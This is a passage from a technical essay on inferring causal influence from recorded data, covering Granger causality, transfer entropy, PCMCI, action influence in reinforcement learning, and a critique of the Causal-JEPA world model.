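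The same study trained models to predict legal Othello moves from a list of earlier moves, and found that they tended to keep only what they needed for that task. When Vafa and colleagues then trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. They also tested whether models learning a new task generalised in the same way to games that had reached the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 with its Othello training and 0.708 without it, although the training helped the four other architectures they tried.

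Richens and Everitt cite an earlier Othello experiment as opposing evidence. Researchers found a representation of the board inside a transformer, and when they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. The two findings are compatible, since a network can represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it when learning something new.

Neither experiment tests for causal edges directly. Vafa and colleagues looked for a physical law and a game state, and their simulated planets did not affect one another. Their results show that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning a general rule that applies to new questions. The hidden-driver example is worse in one respect, because the problem lies in the recordings, and even a model that learned everything in them could not determine what happens when someone sets X.

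## Granger causality, transfer entropy and action influence

The most direct way to find out how X affects Y is to set X and observe Y, but this is often impossible. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) studies how sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures in British Columbia, but researchers can't set the temperature of the Pacific. Similarly, someone with an archive of videos can't move the objects that were filmed. Economists, neuroscientists and climate scientists therefore often use time-lagged influence as a substitute, where X influences Y if the past of X helps to predict Y.

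We can calculate time-lagged influence from recordings alone. Because it uses only past values as predictors, it never gives an arrow from a later event to an earlier one. This rules out one of the three mechanisms in the two-coin example, but not a hidden common cause.

### Granger causality

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger gave a precise definition of causality in terms of prediction, following a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. X Granger-causes Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than Y's past alone (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009, *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*).

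To measure this, a researcher fits two linear regressions. The first predicts Y from its own past and the past of any other recorded variables, Z. The second adds the past of X. The standard measure is

F(X → Y | Z) = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X)

F is zero if X adds nothing. It can't be negative, because an extra predictor never makes the best fit worse. Statisticians know F's large-sample distribution when X adds nothing, so they can test whether a small positive value could be due to chance.

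In the hidden-driver example, an unrecorded wind tilts one boat and then another. The best forecast of the second boat's tilt, Y(t + 1), has an error variance of 1.25 without the first boat's tilt and 0.45 with it, so

F(X → Y) = ln(1.25 / 0.45) ≈ 1.02

F is zero in the other direction, because Y(t) and X(t + 1) come from different gusts. We would get the same pattern if the first boat were towing the second, but here neither boat influences the other. F is nonzero from X to Y only because the wind reaches the first boat first.

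Much of the confusion about Granger causality comes from its name. Barnett and colleagues describe the two regressions purely as predictive models, whose variables may depend on unmeasured ones. They say that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

### Transfer entropy

Granger's measure uses linear regression, so it can miss a nonlinear influence. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y(t + 1) is the square of X(t). X determines Y completely, but the best straight line through the data is flat, so F is zero.

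Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that doesn't assume any particular form of dependence. It uses entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in the uncertainty about one from learning the other. Transfer entropy is the mutual information between the past of X and the next value of Y, given the past of Y:

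T(X → Y) = I(Y(t + 1); past of X | past of Y)

This is the average of

log [ p(y(t + 1) | past of Y, past of X) / p(y(t + 1) | past of Y) ]

In the example of the square, T is about 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty there is about Y.

Before transfer entropy, researchers often used the mutual information between Y and an earlier value of X, without conditioning on Y's past. Schreiber compared the two measures on a simulated row of elements in which each element affected only the next. The transfer entropy against the direction of coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. The lagged mutual information was sometimes positive in both directions because neighbouring elements shared a history.

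Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. More information passed from heart rate to breathing than the other way round, while lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions. Schreiber acknowledged, however, that both could have been responding to a common trigger. Conditioning on a common driver can remove its effect from the calculation, but only if the researcher knows about it and has measured it.

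For normally distributed (Gaussian) variables, transfer entropy contains the same information as Granger's measure. The entropy of a normal variable with variance v is ½ ln(2πev), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The transfer entropy is the entropy that remains without X minus the entropy that remains with X. The constants cancel, so for the two boats

T(X → Y) = ½ ln(1.25 / 0.45) ≈ 0.51 nats

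This is half of F, and Barnett and colleagues prove that F = 2T whenever the variables are jointly Gaussian, including when X, Y and Z are vectors. For other distributions, a positive F generally implies a positive T, but T can be positive when F is zero, as the square shows.

Transfer entropy is more general than Granger causality, but it is harder to use because it requires estimating whole probability distributions. Barnett and colleagues warn that simple estimates often fail to converge to the right value. They also knew of no general result about how the estimates vary by chance, which makes significance hard to test. The generality of transfer entropy doesn't help in the boat example, where its exact value is 0.51 nats but the influence is zero.

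### When a lagged dependence is a causal edge

Lagged dependence does identify causal edges under certain conditions. Suppose we draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X's past improves the prediction of Y, given the past of every other recorded variable. If the causal Markov condition holds, these arrows match the causal graph when:

- the record includes every common cause of the recorded variables
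- no variable affects another within a single time step
- the recordings are frequent enough to separate causes from their effects, and long enough to estimate the dependences
- the faithfulness assumption holds, so no influence is invisible in the data.

The boats example violates the first condition, and measuring the wind imperfectly only partly fixes this. With the noisy wind gauge, the error variance is 0.45 without X and 0.36 with X. F falls from 1.02 to 0.22, which would still be easy to distinguish from zero with a long enough recording. Runge and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations. When measurement noise was about as large as the system's own random variation, their method no longer accounted properly for common drivers and inferred too many false causal links.

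Recording a common cause helps only if the calculation conditions on it. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in branching networks, where one variable can drive several others, transfer entropy without the right conditioning produces many false links.

The second condition fails if an effect follows its cause too quickly for the camera to capture them in separate frames. Suppose someone sets a switch up or down at random before each frame, and a lamp responds before the frame is taken. The switch's earlier positions carry no information about its present one, so they don't help to predict the lamp. The lagged test finds no influence, although the switch controls the lamp completely. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024), a review, describes methods that also look for effects within a time step, but time order no longer determines the direction of those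 effects.

Recording too slowly can rearrange the whole graph. Suppose C affects A one step later, A affects B one step after that, and C is a fresh random number at every step:

A(t + 1) = C(t) + noise

B(t + 1) = A(t) + noise

If we keep only every second frame, C(t) still helps to predict B(t + 2), because its effect has passed through A in the missing frame. But C(t) no longer predicts A(t + 2), which depends on the missing C(t + 1), and A(t) no longer predicts B(t + 2), which depends on the missing A(t + 1). Both true arrows therefore disappear, leaving only an arrow directly from C to B. C does influence B, but an engineer who trusted this graph would expect holding A still to make no difference to B.

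Faithfulness fails when influences cancel out, as with the perfect thermostat. It can also fail without cancellation, when two causes have an effect only in combination.

### Influence that belongs to a pair

Suppose a staircase light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. The switch positions, A and B, are each set by tossing a fair coin, and the light, Y, responds one time step later. Y is the "exclusive or" of A and B, written Y = A xor B.

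| Switch A | Switch B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

If we know only that A is up, the light is still equally likely to be on or off. The transfer entropy from A to Y is therefore zero, as it is from B to Y. Someone who tested each pair of variables would conclude that neither switch affects the light. But once we know B's position, learning A's removes all uncertainty about the light, so the transfer entropy from A to Y given B is 1 bit.

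The staircase example also shows why we needed two causal definitions earlier. If B stays random, setting A doesn't change the probability that the light is on, so A has no causal influence on Y by the first definition. But the causal graph must still include an arrow from A to Y, because A determines whether the light is on whenever someone holds B fixed.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use this example to argue that transfer entropy can underestimate influence. They also argue that it can overestimate the flow of information. Their example of this works like a lamp with a push button. At each step the button is pressed or not with equal probability, and a press changes the lamp from on to off or from off to on:

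lamp(t + 1) = lamp(t) xor button(t)

James and colleagues conclude that the information about the lamp's next state comes from the button and the lamp's past together. The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is 1 bit, which suggests that all the information comes from the button. But the button's history alone provides no information, and adding the lamp's history then provides 1 bit. Since there is only 1 bit of uncertainty in total, the button and the lamp's past can't each be the source of a whole bit.

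They explain the problem by dividing what two inputs reveal about an output into four parts. R is what both inputs reveal redundantly, U₁ and U₂ are what only one of them reveals, and S is what they reveal only in combination. Then

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S

These formulas show that conditioning on X₂ subtracts R but adds S, so it does not simply subtract the influence of X₂, as people often think. For the staircase, S is 1 bit and the other terms are zero. James and colleagues think U₁ might be a good measure of information flow, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure U₁ in general.

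This criticism is convincing if the aim is to measure how much information came from each source, but it matters less if the aim is only to find causal edges. Pressing the button changes the lamp, so the arrow is correct even if the bit can't be attributed to the button alone. Proper conditioning also recovers the two correct arrows in the staircase example. The graph still doesn't show that the switches work in combination, which is why James and colleagues recommend hypergraphs, whose edges can connect more than two variables. A graph of attention edges has the same limitation.

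### Information transfer and causal effect

When one gear turns another at a constant speed, the second gear's past positions already predict its next position perfectly, so adding the first gear's position can't improve the forecast. The transfer entropy from the first gear to the second is zero, although the second gear would stop if someone removed the first.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that researchers had been using one word for both information transfer, which is how much the source helps predict the destination's next state, and causal effect, which is how much changing the source would alter that state. They measured both in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule (they used rule 54) sets each cell's new value using only the last values of that cell and its two neighbours.

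They measured causal effect with information flow, a quantity that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined. It resembles transfer entropy, but its probabilities describe what would happen if someone set the values of the source and the other causes. The table gives the averages for the effect of each cell's left-hand neighbour.

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given 16 past states of the cell | 0.080 |
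| The same, also given the right-hand neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, given 1 past state and the right-hand neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

Most of the row settles into a background that repeats every few steps. Given its last 16 states, a cell in the background is almost perfectly predictable, like the second gear, so the transfer entropy there is nearly zero, even though changing the cell's neighbour would change the cell. Transfer entropy is concentrated in gliders, small patterns that move across the background and that a cell's own past doesn't predict. The information flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because every cell follows the same rule.

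Conditioning on only one past state makes transfer entropy almost equal to information flow, because only the last of a cell's own past states directly affects its next value. The extra 15 states aren't causes of that value and only help a forecaster work out what the neighbour is probably doing. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore advise researchers who can't intervene to condition only on the past states that directly affect the destination. This is good advice but hard to follow, since the researcher is usually trying to find out which states those are.

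A world model given a long history could easily have the same problem. If a video shows one gear turning another, a model can predict the second gear's motion from that gear's earlier motion, without using the first gear. Its low dependence on the first gear would describe the model correctly but would wrongly suggest that the first gear has little effect on the second. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) describes a less extreme version, in which correlation lowers both measures.

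Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy from cells two places away, which can't affect a cell within one step. It was positive until they conditioned on the cells in between, and then it fell to zero. So transfer entropy misses real influences when it is conditioned on too much of the cell's own past, and it shows false ones when the cell's neighbours are left out.

No choice of conditioning variables helps if the recordings never include the situation in which the cause has its effect. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if something flammable is nearby. If every recorded short circuit happened in an empty concrete room, transfer entropy can't reveal the link.

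### How PCMCI chooses its conditions

Runge and colleagues use the Pacific example to explain why conditioning on everything works badly with limited data. They had 468 months of records and considered lags of up to six months.

The plain correlation between the Pacific and Canadian temperatures was about 0.3 at a lag of two months, but there was also a correlation in the wrong direction, from Canada to the Pacific. Conditioning on the past of both variables removed the false link and left a partial correlation of 0.10 (p = 0.037) for the true one. The next analysis included an artificial variable that depended on the Pacific temperature but had no effect on Canada. Since this variable contained some of the same information as the Pacific temperature, it reduced the partial correlation to 0.09. The test then detected the true link in only 53 per cent of simulated cases, and in only 40 per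 cent with six more irrelevant variables.

Adding variables makes a causal interpretation more credible, because any of them might be the common cause, but each one also makes the true links harder to find. Runge and colleagues propose PCMCI, a two-stage method meant to condition on only the variables that matter.

In the first stage, it looks for the likely parents of each variable separately:

1. It starts with every recorded variable at every lag up to the limit. In the last version of the Pacific example, nine variables and six lags give 54 candidates.
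2. It removes the candidates that have no association with the target.
3. It removes any candidate that becomes independent of the target given the strongest remaining candidate.
4. It repeats this with the two strongest, then the three strongest, and so on until there are no more conditions to add.

This stage is a version of the PC algorithm, an older method invented by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It uses a lenient threshold because keeping an irrelevant candidate does less harm than losing a true parent. In simulations with 100 variables, it found over 80 per cent of the true parents. Over 80 per cent of the candidates it kept were not parents, but the list was still much shorter than the full set.

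The second stage, the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test, decides which arrows to draw. To test an arrow from X to Y, it conditions on the likely parents of both. In theory, conditioning on Y's parents would be enough to expose indirect links and recorded common causes. The test adds X's parents because many variables change slowly. In a short record, two slow variables can rise together several times by chance, which looks like strong evidence if we count every month as a separate observation. X's parents usually include its own recent past, so conditioning on them leaves only what was new in X at that moment.

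With these conditions, the Pacific link had a partial correlation of about 0.10 in all three versions of the example, and PCMCI detected it more than 80 per cent of the time even with all the irrelevant variables.

PCMCI solves the problem of too many recorded variables, but it can't condition on a variable that nobody recorded. In the example of the boats, neither tilt has a recorded parent, so the MCI test would use the plain correlation between X(t) and Y(t + 1), which is 0.8. The false arrow between the boats would look eight times as strong as the true one from the Pacific. Runge and colleagues say that "causal" in their results must be understood relative to the included variables. *Causality for Earth Science* lists a variant called LPCMCI ("latent PCMCI"), but no method can recover information about the wind that isn't in the data.

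The first stage would also usually fail on the staircase light. Neither switch alone is associated with the light, so step 2 would normally remove both before the method tested them together. Runge and colleagues regard the absence of an arrow as a more robust finding than its presence, because it doesn't require a complete record of common causes. That seems reasonable for the climate, but less so for switches, gears and thermostats, where the faithfulness assumption often fails.

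### Causal action influence

An agent in a world model can choose its own actions, which is an advantage over researchers who can only observe, such as climate scientists. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) uses this to define a measure of whether an agent can affect an object at a given moment. The answer depends on the state. For example, a robot arm can move a cup only when the cup is within reach. In the local causal graph, the measure detects whether there is an arrow from the action to the object's next state.

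If s is the present state of everything, A is the action and S′ⱼ is the next state of object j, their measure is

Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

Action influence in state s is the mutual information between the agent's action and an object's next state when the agent chooses its action at random. It resembles one-step transfer entropy, except that it conditions on the full state and gives a separate value for each state rather than an average over all states.

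For example, suppose a robot pushes left or right with equal probability. If a ball is out of reach, the push doesn't affect it and the influence is 0. If the ball is within reach and always moves in the direction of the push, the influence is 1 bit. If it moves in that direction 80 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction the rest of the time, the influence is about 0.28 bits.

The measure describes the situation, not any particular action. An arm next to a cup has influence over it even while moving away, because another action would have moved the cup.

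#### Why a random action allows a causal reading

In the earlier example of the two boxes, the expert's log was misleading because the expert's choice revealed where the prize was. If an agent instead chooses its action without any connection to the hidden causes of the object's next state, the action reveals nothing about them, so

p(s′ⱼ | s, a) = p(s′ⱼ | s, do(a))

Hidden causes may still affect the object, but they can't make the action look influential when it isn't. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

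Seitzer and colleagues also prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under one random policy, it does so under every policy that gives all actions some probability. One such policy is therefore enough to decide whether the arrow exists, and they use the one that makes all actions equally likely. The size of the influence can still change with the policy.

The action also has to be independent of hidden causes in the model's training data. A model trained on the log of the expert, who knew where the prize was, would predict a prize in whichever box someone opens. Even if we then chose boxes at random inside that model, the measured influence of the action on the prize's location would still be 1 bit, although opening a box doesn't move the prize.

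Seitzer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the recorded state includes everything relevant. The training data can then come from an agent that chooses its actions based on the state, because no hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome.

#### Estimating the influence from a learned model

In a continuous world, the same state almost never occurs twice, so nobody can observe many different actions taken from it. Seitzer and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the object's next state from the current state and action. The network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over that next state.

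To estimate the influence in state s, they draw 64 random actions and run the network once with each. They average the 64 predicted distributions and measure the KL divergence of each one from that average. The estimate is the mean of these 64 divergences. If the object is out of reach, all the predictions are the same and the estimate is zero. They count the agent as having influence when the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

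Changing one input to a network and comparing the outputs tests whether the model depends on that input. The result is evidence about the world only if the network's predictions are right for actions the agent didn't take, so the training data have to cover those actions. Seitzer and colleagues found that deep networks sometimes failed to learn the relationship between actions and objects.

#### What the experiments found

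They tested the measure in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent on a line has to slide an object to a target by running into it. The researchers determined exactly when the agent had influence by trying its strongest action in each direction. In the second, a robot arm picks up an object. Here they estimated how far the arm could move in one step and checked whether the object was within that range. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

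| Method | Sliding task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Contact between agent and object | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Prediction uncertainty does well in the table, but it produced many false alarms. On the sliding task, its average precision (a score that falls when a method flags states without influence) was 0.47, compared with 0.98 for causal action influence.

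The attention weights were no better than chance. Following Pitis and colleagues, the researchers trained a small transformer with separate tokens for the agent, the object and the action. They multiplied the attention matrices of all its layers and used the resulting weight from the action to the object. On the sliding task, the AUROC also had a spread of 0.31 across the five training runs.

This is direct evidence against reading that weight as a causal edge, because the weight was tested against what the agent could do in the simulator. But the two methods used different networks, so the transformer may have learned the task badly. A fairer comparison would calculate action influence from the transformer's own predictions. If that worked while its attention weights failed, the weights would clearly be the problem.

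In one recording, the arm hovered near the object for several steps without touching it, and the measure gave a low estimate of influence although the object was within reach. The measure also performed worse on recordings of random actions, where the agent had influence in only 3.3 per cent of the steps. A low estimate may therefore mean that the model hasn't learned about an influence that exists.

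Seitzer and colleagues also used the measure to help agents learn. When they rewarded the simulated arm only for having influence over the object, it learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. When they added this reward to the normal task reward, the arm reached a 60 per cent success rate four times faster. In another environment, the object stood on a table that turned by itself, so it often moved without the arm. Replaying the attempts in which the arm had more influence still sped up learning there, but the recorded state included the table's angle and how far it was about to turn. If the table's movement had been hidden, the assumption of a complete state would have failed.

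The causal reading applies only to the action. Nobody chose the positions of the other objects at random, so the same calculation with ball B in place of the action could again indicate an influence where there is only a common cause. To find out whether B affects A, a robot would have to move B to different places, chosen independently of anything else that affects A, and observe A. Seitzer and colleagues leave influence between objects to future work.

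## How Causal-JEPA defines influence

Causal-JEPA tries to solve the problem that Seitzer and colleagues left open, influence between objects, using only recordings. Nam and colleagues, who presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), hide an object's past during training, so the network must infer what the object did from what the others did. JEPA stands for "joint embedding predictive architecture", a design that predicts learned features of the missing part of an input instead of its pixels.

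### How the model learns

Training on a video clip goes as follows:

1. An encoder trained beforehand turns each frame into slots. Its parameters stay fixed from then on.
2. The training procedure picks some objects at random and replaces their slots with mask tokens in every past frame except the first.
3. It also puts mask tokens in place of every object in the future frames.
4. A transformer, which can attend both forwards and backwards in time, predicts all the missing slots at once.
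5. An optimiser reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual slots, in past and future frames together.

The slot that remains in the first frame is the identity anchor. The transformer receives the slots in no particular order, so without an anchor it couldn't tell which ball a mask token stood for. The mask token for object i in frame τ is

mask tokenᵢ(τ) = φ(zᵢ(t₀)) + e(τ)

where zᵢ(t₀) is the object's slot in the first frame, φ is a learned linear map, and e(τ) is a vector that marks the frame.

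Suppose a clip shows three billiard balls, A, B and C, for six frames, and the procedure hides B after the first frame. The transformer still has the positions of A and C in all six frames. If A rolls towards B and stops abruptly in the fourth frame, the transformer can infer that B rolled away at about A's earlier speed.

A ball usually carries on as it was, so a network can get a low error by continuing each ball's own motion and ignoring collisions. Hiding B's history prevents the network from taking this shortcut for B. After training, the model predicts the future from the complete, unmasked history.

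### What "causal" means in Causal-JEPA

Nam and colleagues define causal influence operationally as "time-lagged predictive dependencies" to avoid reading attention weights as "instantaneous causal edges". This is a sensible worry, because the transformer processes several frames at once, and A's token in frame 5 can attend to B's token in frame 5. Reading that weight as a causal edge would mean that B affects A without any time passing.

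The definition resembles Granger causality but also requires the dependencies to stay stable when the training procedure hides objects. It does not require the true causal graph to be identifiable, and Nam and colleagues explicitly allow for hidden common causes. The upwind sailing boat therefore has a causal influence on the second boat in this sense, although neither boat affects the other. A reader who knows only the model's name would probably expect a stronger definition of causal influence.

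Time lags also depend on the frame rate. For a robotic pushing task called Push-T, the model uses every fifth frame, so a push can begin and move the block between two recorded frames. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) simulated six objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and trained a model to recover the links from the order in which the objects responded to an intervention. When each recorded step covered one stage of the process, the model recovered the direct links almost perfectly (F1 score 0.999). The score fell to 0.549 when each step covered two stages, because a chain from A to B to C then looks the same as A affecting B and C separately.

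### The influence neighborhood

The central definition in the theory is that of an influence neighborhood. Take the state z of a hidden object at some moment, and let V be everything that remains visible in the history window, including the object's identity anchor. An influence neighborhood N is a subset of V such that

p(z | V) = p(z | N)

and no smaller part of N would do. In other words, someone who has N can't improve the estimate of the hidden state by looking at the rest of V.

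This definition allows instantaneous links, which the time-lagged definition was meant to exclude. V contains the other objects in every frame of the window, so N may include states from the same moment as z. If two gears mesh, for example, the present position of one reveals the present position of the other, so a single token from the same frame could be the whole neighborhood.

N may also include effects of the hidden object. Suppose a puppeteer moves one hand at random, and the puppet follows a frame later:

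puppet(t + 1) = hand(t) + noise

where the hand's position has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. If the training procedure hides the hand, the best clue to where it was is where the puppet went next. Using this clue lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.2, so the puppet belongs to the hand's influence neighborhood. But the puppet's past doesn't help at all to forecast the hand, whose movements are random, and the puppet certainly doesn't move the hand.

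Nam and colleagues describe a neighborhood as independent of the direction of time and acknowledge that it can contain causally downstream variables. They still argue that the lesson transfers to forecasting, because if the same mechanism governs every transition, recovering an object's hidden state depends on the same variables that govern its movement forward in time. The puppet seems to be a counterexample. Its mechanism never changes, yet the puppet is needed to recover the hand but not to forecast it.

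The argument works better for collisions, where influence runs both ways. When ball A hits ball B, each changes the other's path and helps recover the other's hidden state. Influence neighborhoods might therefore be a decent guide to which balls interacted on a billiard table, but they would be a poor guide for puppets, thermometers or anything else where influence runs in one direction.

Another difficulty is that the same state may have several influence neighborhoods. Suppose a rigid rod of known length joins B to A, and A rolls in a straight line at constant speed. A's position in the last frame is enough to locate B in that frame. A's positions in any two earlier frames are also enough, since they give its speed. Both sets are minimal, because neither would be enough with a position removed. Nam and colleagues write about the influence neighborhood as if it were unique, but two perfect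 networks could use different ones.

### Theorem 1 and the conditional mean

Theorem 1 states that the estimate of a hidden slot with the lowest squared error is the slot's mean given its influence neighborhood, so any predictor that doesn't use the information in the neighborhood must have a larger error than necessary.

The first part is correct. If m is the mean of z given everything visible, then any other estimate h has an expected error of

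E‖z − h‖² = E‖z − m‖² + E‖m − h‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on h, and the second is zero only when h equals m. N and V give the same distribution for z, so they also give the same mean.

The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because the neighborhood preserves the whole distribution of z, while minimizing squared error requires only its mean. Suppose a buoy bobs at random around its average height, with a variance of 1 in calm weather and 9 in a storm, and a flag shows which weather it is. The flag belongs to the neighborhood because it changes the distribution. But the best estimate of the buoy's height is its average height in both kinds of weather. If calm and stormy weather are equally common, the expected squared error is 5 whether the network uses the flag or ignores it.

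Nam and colleagues could repair this by requiring only equal means, since they don't need the full distributions p(z | V) and p(z | N) to be equal. The gap may also be smaller in practice than it looks. A slot is a vector of learned features, and if one of these were the square of the buoy's height above its average, that feature would have a mean of 1 in calm weather and 9 in a storm, so the network would need the flag after all.

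Redundancy is also a problem for the conclusion. A network that locates B from two early positions of A can ignore A's last position without increasing its loss, even if we chose that position as the neighborhood. The network still uses the same information, so the theorem holds if it only requires the network to use that information. But Nam and colleagues also say the theorem means that ignoring the neighborhood's variables increases the loss, which is false here.

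To recover a hidden object as well as possible, a network must use all visible information that changes the object's expected state. Nam and colleagues present the theorem as a claim about predictive sufficiency, not as a way to find true causal interactions.

### From the neighborhood to the attention map

According to Corollary 1, training with many different masks encourages attention patterns that align with the influence neighborhood and that people can interpret as "a soft, local relational structure".

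Once the network has the variables in the neighborhood, other variables add no information about the hidden state, so attending to them can't lower the error. A sufficiently flexible network therefore has optimal solutions that concentrate attention on the neighborhood. Nam and colleagues correctly say that such solutions "exist", but they don't show that training finds one of them instead of an optimal solution with a different attention pattern.

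Such alternatives are easy to construct. In the earlier boat example, the best estimate of the second boat's tilt was 0.8 times the first boat's. One attention head could produce this estimate by giving the first boat a weight of 0.8 and a passing gull a weight of 0.2, with the gull's value set to zero. Another could give the boat 0.1 and the gull 0.9, keep the gull's value at zero, and make the boat's value eight times as large. The two heads make the same predictions and have the same loss, but the second puts most of its attention weight on the gull. Attention sinks show that trained transformers sometimes behave like the second head.

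Varying the masks doesn't obviously rule out the second head, because masks change which estimates the network has to produce, not how it should divide each estimate between weights and values. The training objective also has no penalty on attention edges like SPARTAN's. The transformer has six layers with 16 heads each, and the corollary doesn't specify which of the 96 attention maps should match the neighborhood.

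Nam and colleagues support the corollary by comparing it with invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for predictive relationships that hold across several environments. That method relies on differences in how the environments generate their data, but, as Nam and colleagues point out, the masks all apply to a single dataset.

### Masking as an intervention on observability

Nam and colleagues call masking a "latent intervention on observability". They state that it restricts the information available to the predictor and does not change the dynamics of the world. Resani and Shi make the same distinction.

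In the earlier example of the two coins, whichever coin we hide, the best prediction is that it matches the other with a probability of 0.8. This is true under all three mechanisms, so no amount of masking can distinguish them. Changing the mask only changes which of the recorded variables we predict, while their joint distribution stays the same.

Masking may still help a network learn what is in the recordings. If collisions are rare, hiding one of the balls makes each collision count for more in training. In an environment without hidden common causes, a network that attends more to past interactions might well end up closer to the causal structure, but that benefit would come from the environment and the training signal together.

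The February 2026 preprint had "Object-Level Latent Interventions" in its title. Nam and colleagues changed "Interventions" to "Masking" for the conference version. "Masking" is a better description, though the abstract still refers to latent interventions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* presents the model as an attempt to encode causal factors and not only statistical regularities, but masking alone couldn't do this for the coins.

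### Answering questions about videos

The main experiment uses CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. The questions are descriptive, explanatory, predictive or counterfactual, such as what would happen if a certain object were absent. Nam and colleagues compared Causal-JEPA with the same network trained without hiding any object's history. They tried two encoders, VideoSAUR and SAVi. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly.

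| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR | SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68 | 41.10 |
| 1 | 49.67 | 43.13 |
| 2 | 50.25 | 60.19 |
| 3 | 63.60 | 43.77 |
| 4 | 68.81 | 34.06 |

With VideoSAUR, accuracy rises with each additional hidden object, by 21 points in total. With SAVi, it peaks at two hidden objects and then falls to 7 points below the unmasked model, so the best setting for VideoSAUR is the worst for SAVi. Nam and colleagues suggest that too much masking removes useful information and that the right amount depends on the encoder. This is plausible, but it means the method's advantage depends on tuning. With SAVi and two hidden objects, Causal-JEPA beat two earlier models, SlotFormer (47.29 per cent) and OCVP-Seq (56.06 per cent), but it would have scored below both with one or three hidden objects.

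The counterfactual scores don't show whether the world model can predict the results of interventions. The model receives the actual video and predicts how it continues, from frame 128 to frame 160. A second network, ALOE, then learns to answer all the questions from the resulting slots. The world model never has to predict what would happen if an object were removed from the scene. Better scores are still useful evidence that the slots contain more information that ALOE can use.

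Masking didn't remove an especially large share of the mistakes on counterfactual questions either. With VideoSAUR and four hidden objects, it removed about 40 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent on explanatory questions, 48 per cent on predictive ones and 31 per cent on descriptive ones. The counterfactual score rose by the most points partly because it started lowest.

Nam and colleagues also tried masking that ignores object boundaries. Token masking hides random slots in random frames, and tube masking hides contiguous blocks of them. At the largest masking budget, both did about as well on CLEVRER as hiding whole objects, although their results varied more with the budget.

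This doesn't fit well with the theory that hiding an object's whole history matters because the network could otherwise fill the gaps from nearby frames of the same object. If token masking hides four-sevenths of the tokens at random, a given object loses all five of its later past frames only about 6 per cent of the time. So the network can usually use this shortcut, and it still does well. Perhaps masking mainly works as regularisation, making the task harder and discouraging the network from relying on any one token. Nam and colleagues mention this effect, and point out that with so few tokens the masking strategies can't differ much.

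### Planning in Push-T

In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position. A planner uses the world model to choose the agent's actions, so success depends partly on whether the model predicts their effects correctly. This makes Push-T more relevant to causal influence than the CLEVRER questions.

| Model | Tokens per frame | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-based model (DINO-WM) | 196 | 91.33 |
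| The same predictor with slots | 6 | 60.67 |
| Causal-JEPA without history masking | 6 | 76.00 |
| Causal-JEPA, one object hidden | 6 | 88.67 |

History masking added almost 13 points, bringing Causal-JEPA close to a patch-based model that uses far more tokens. Evaluating 50 attempts took 673 seconds with Causal-JEPA and 5,763 seconds with the patch-based model. These results are good evidence that masking helps to build an efficient planner. They are weaker evidence about influence between objects, because the planner sets only the action, and a model could succeed whatever its attention maps look like.

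Resani and Shi tested the effects of actions more directly. They ran a simulator twice from the same state, once with a real action and once with none, and measured whether a model could predict when the action would move the block. They used Causal-JEPA's frozen Push-T encoder but trained their own version of the masked predictor. They also added a pattern to the image border that correlated positively with contact in training and negatively in the test.

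The masked model's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Resani and Shi's method, which trains on the difference between the two runs, reached 0.69. These results suggest that a model trained by masking can pick up a cue unrelated to what its actions cause. They don't contradict the planning result, because the misleading border pattern was absent there.

Resani and Shi are comparing a rival method with their own, so their control is important. They trained another model on both runs, with and without the action, as ordinary examples, without comparing them. Their method scored only 0.025 higher than this control on AUROC and made larger errors, by 9.3 per cent for the block's position and 6.5 per cent for the size and direction of the action's effect. Most of the advantage over masking therefore seems to come from training on both runs rather than from their special objective.

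### The missing test against a known graph

Nam and colleagues examined attention maps on PHYRE, a set of physical puzzles with falling and colliding objects. In the example they show, the model trained without history masking spread its attention widely, while Causal-JEPA concentrated on the object involved in the interaction. Causal-JEPA's predicted motions also looked more physically plausible in the cases they selected.

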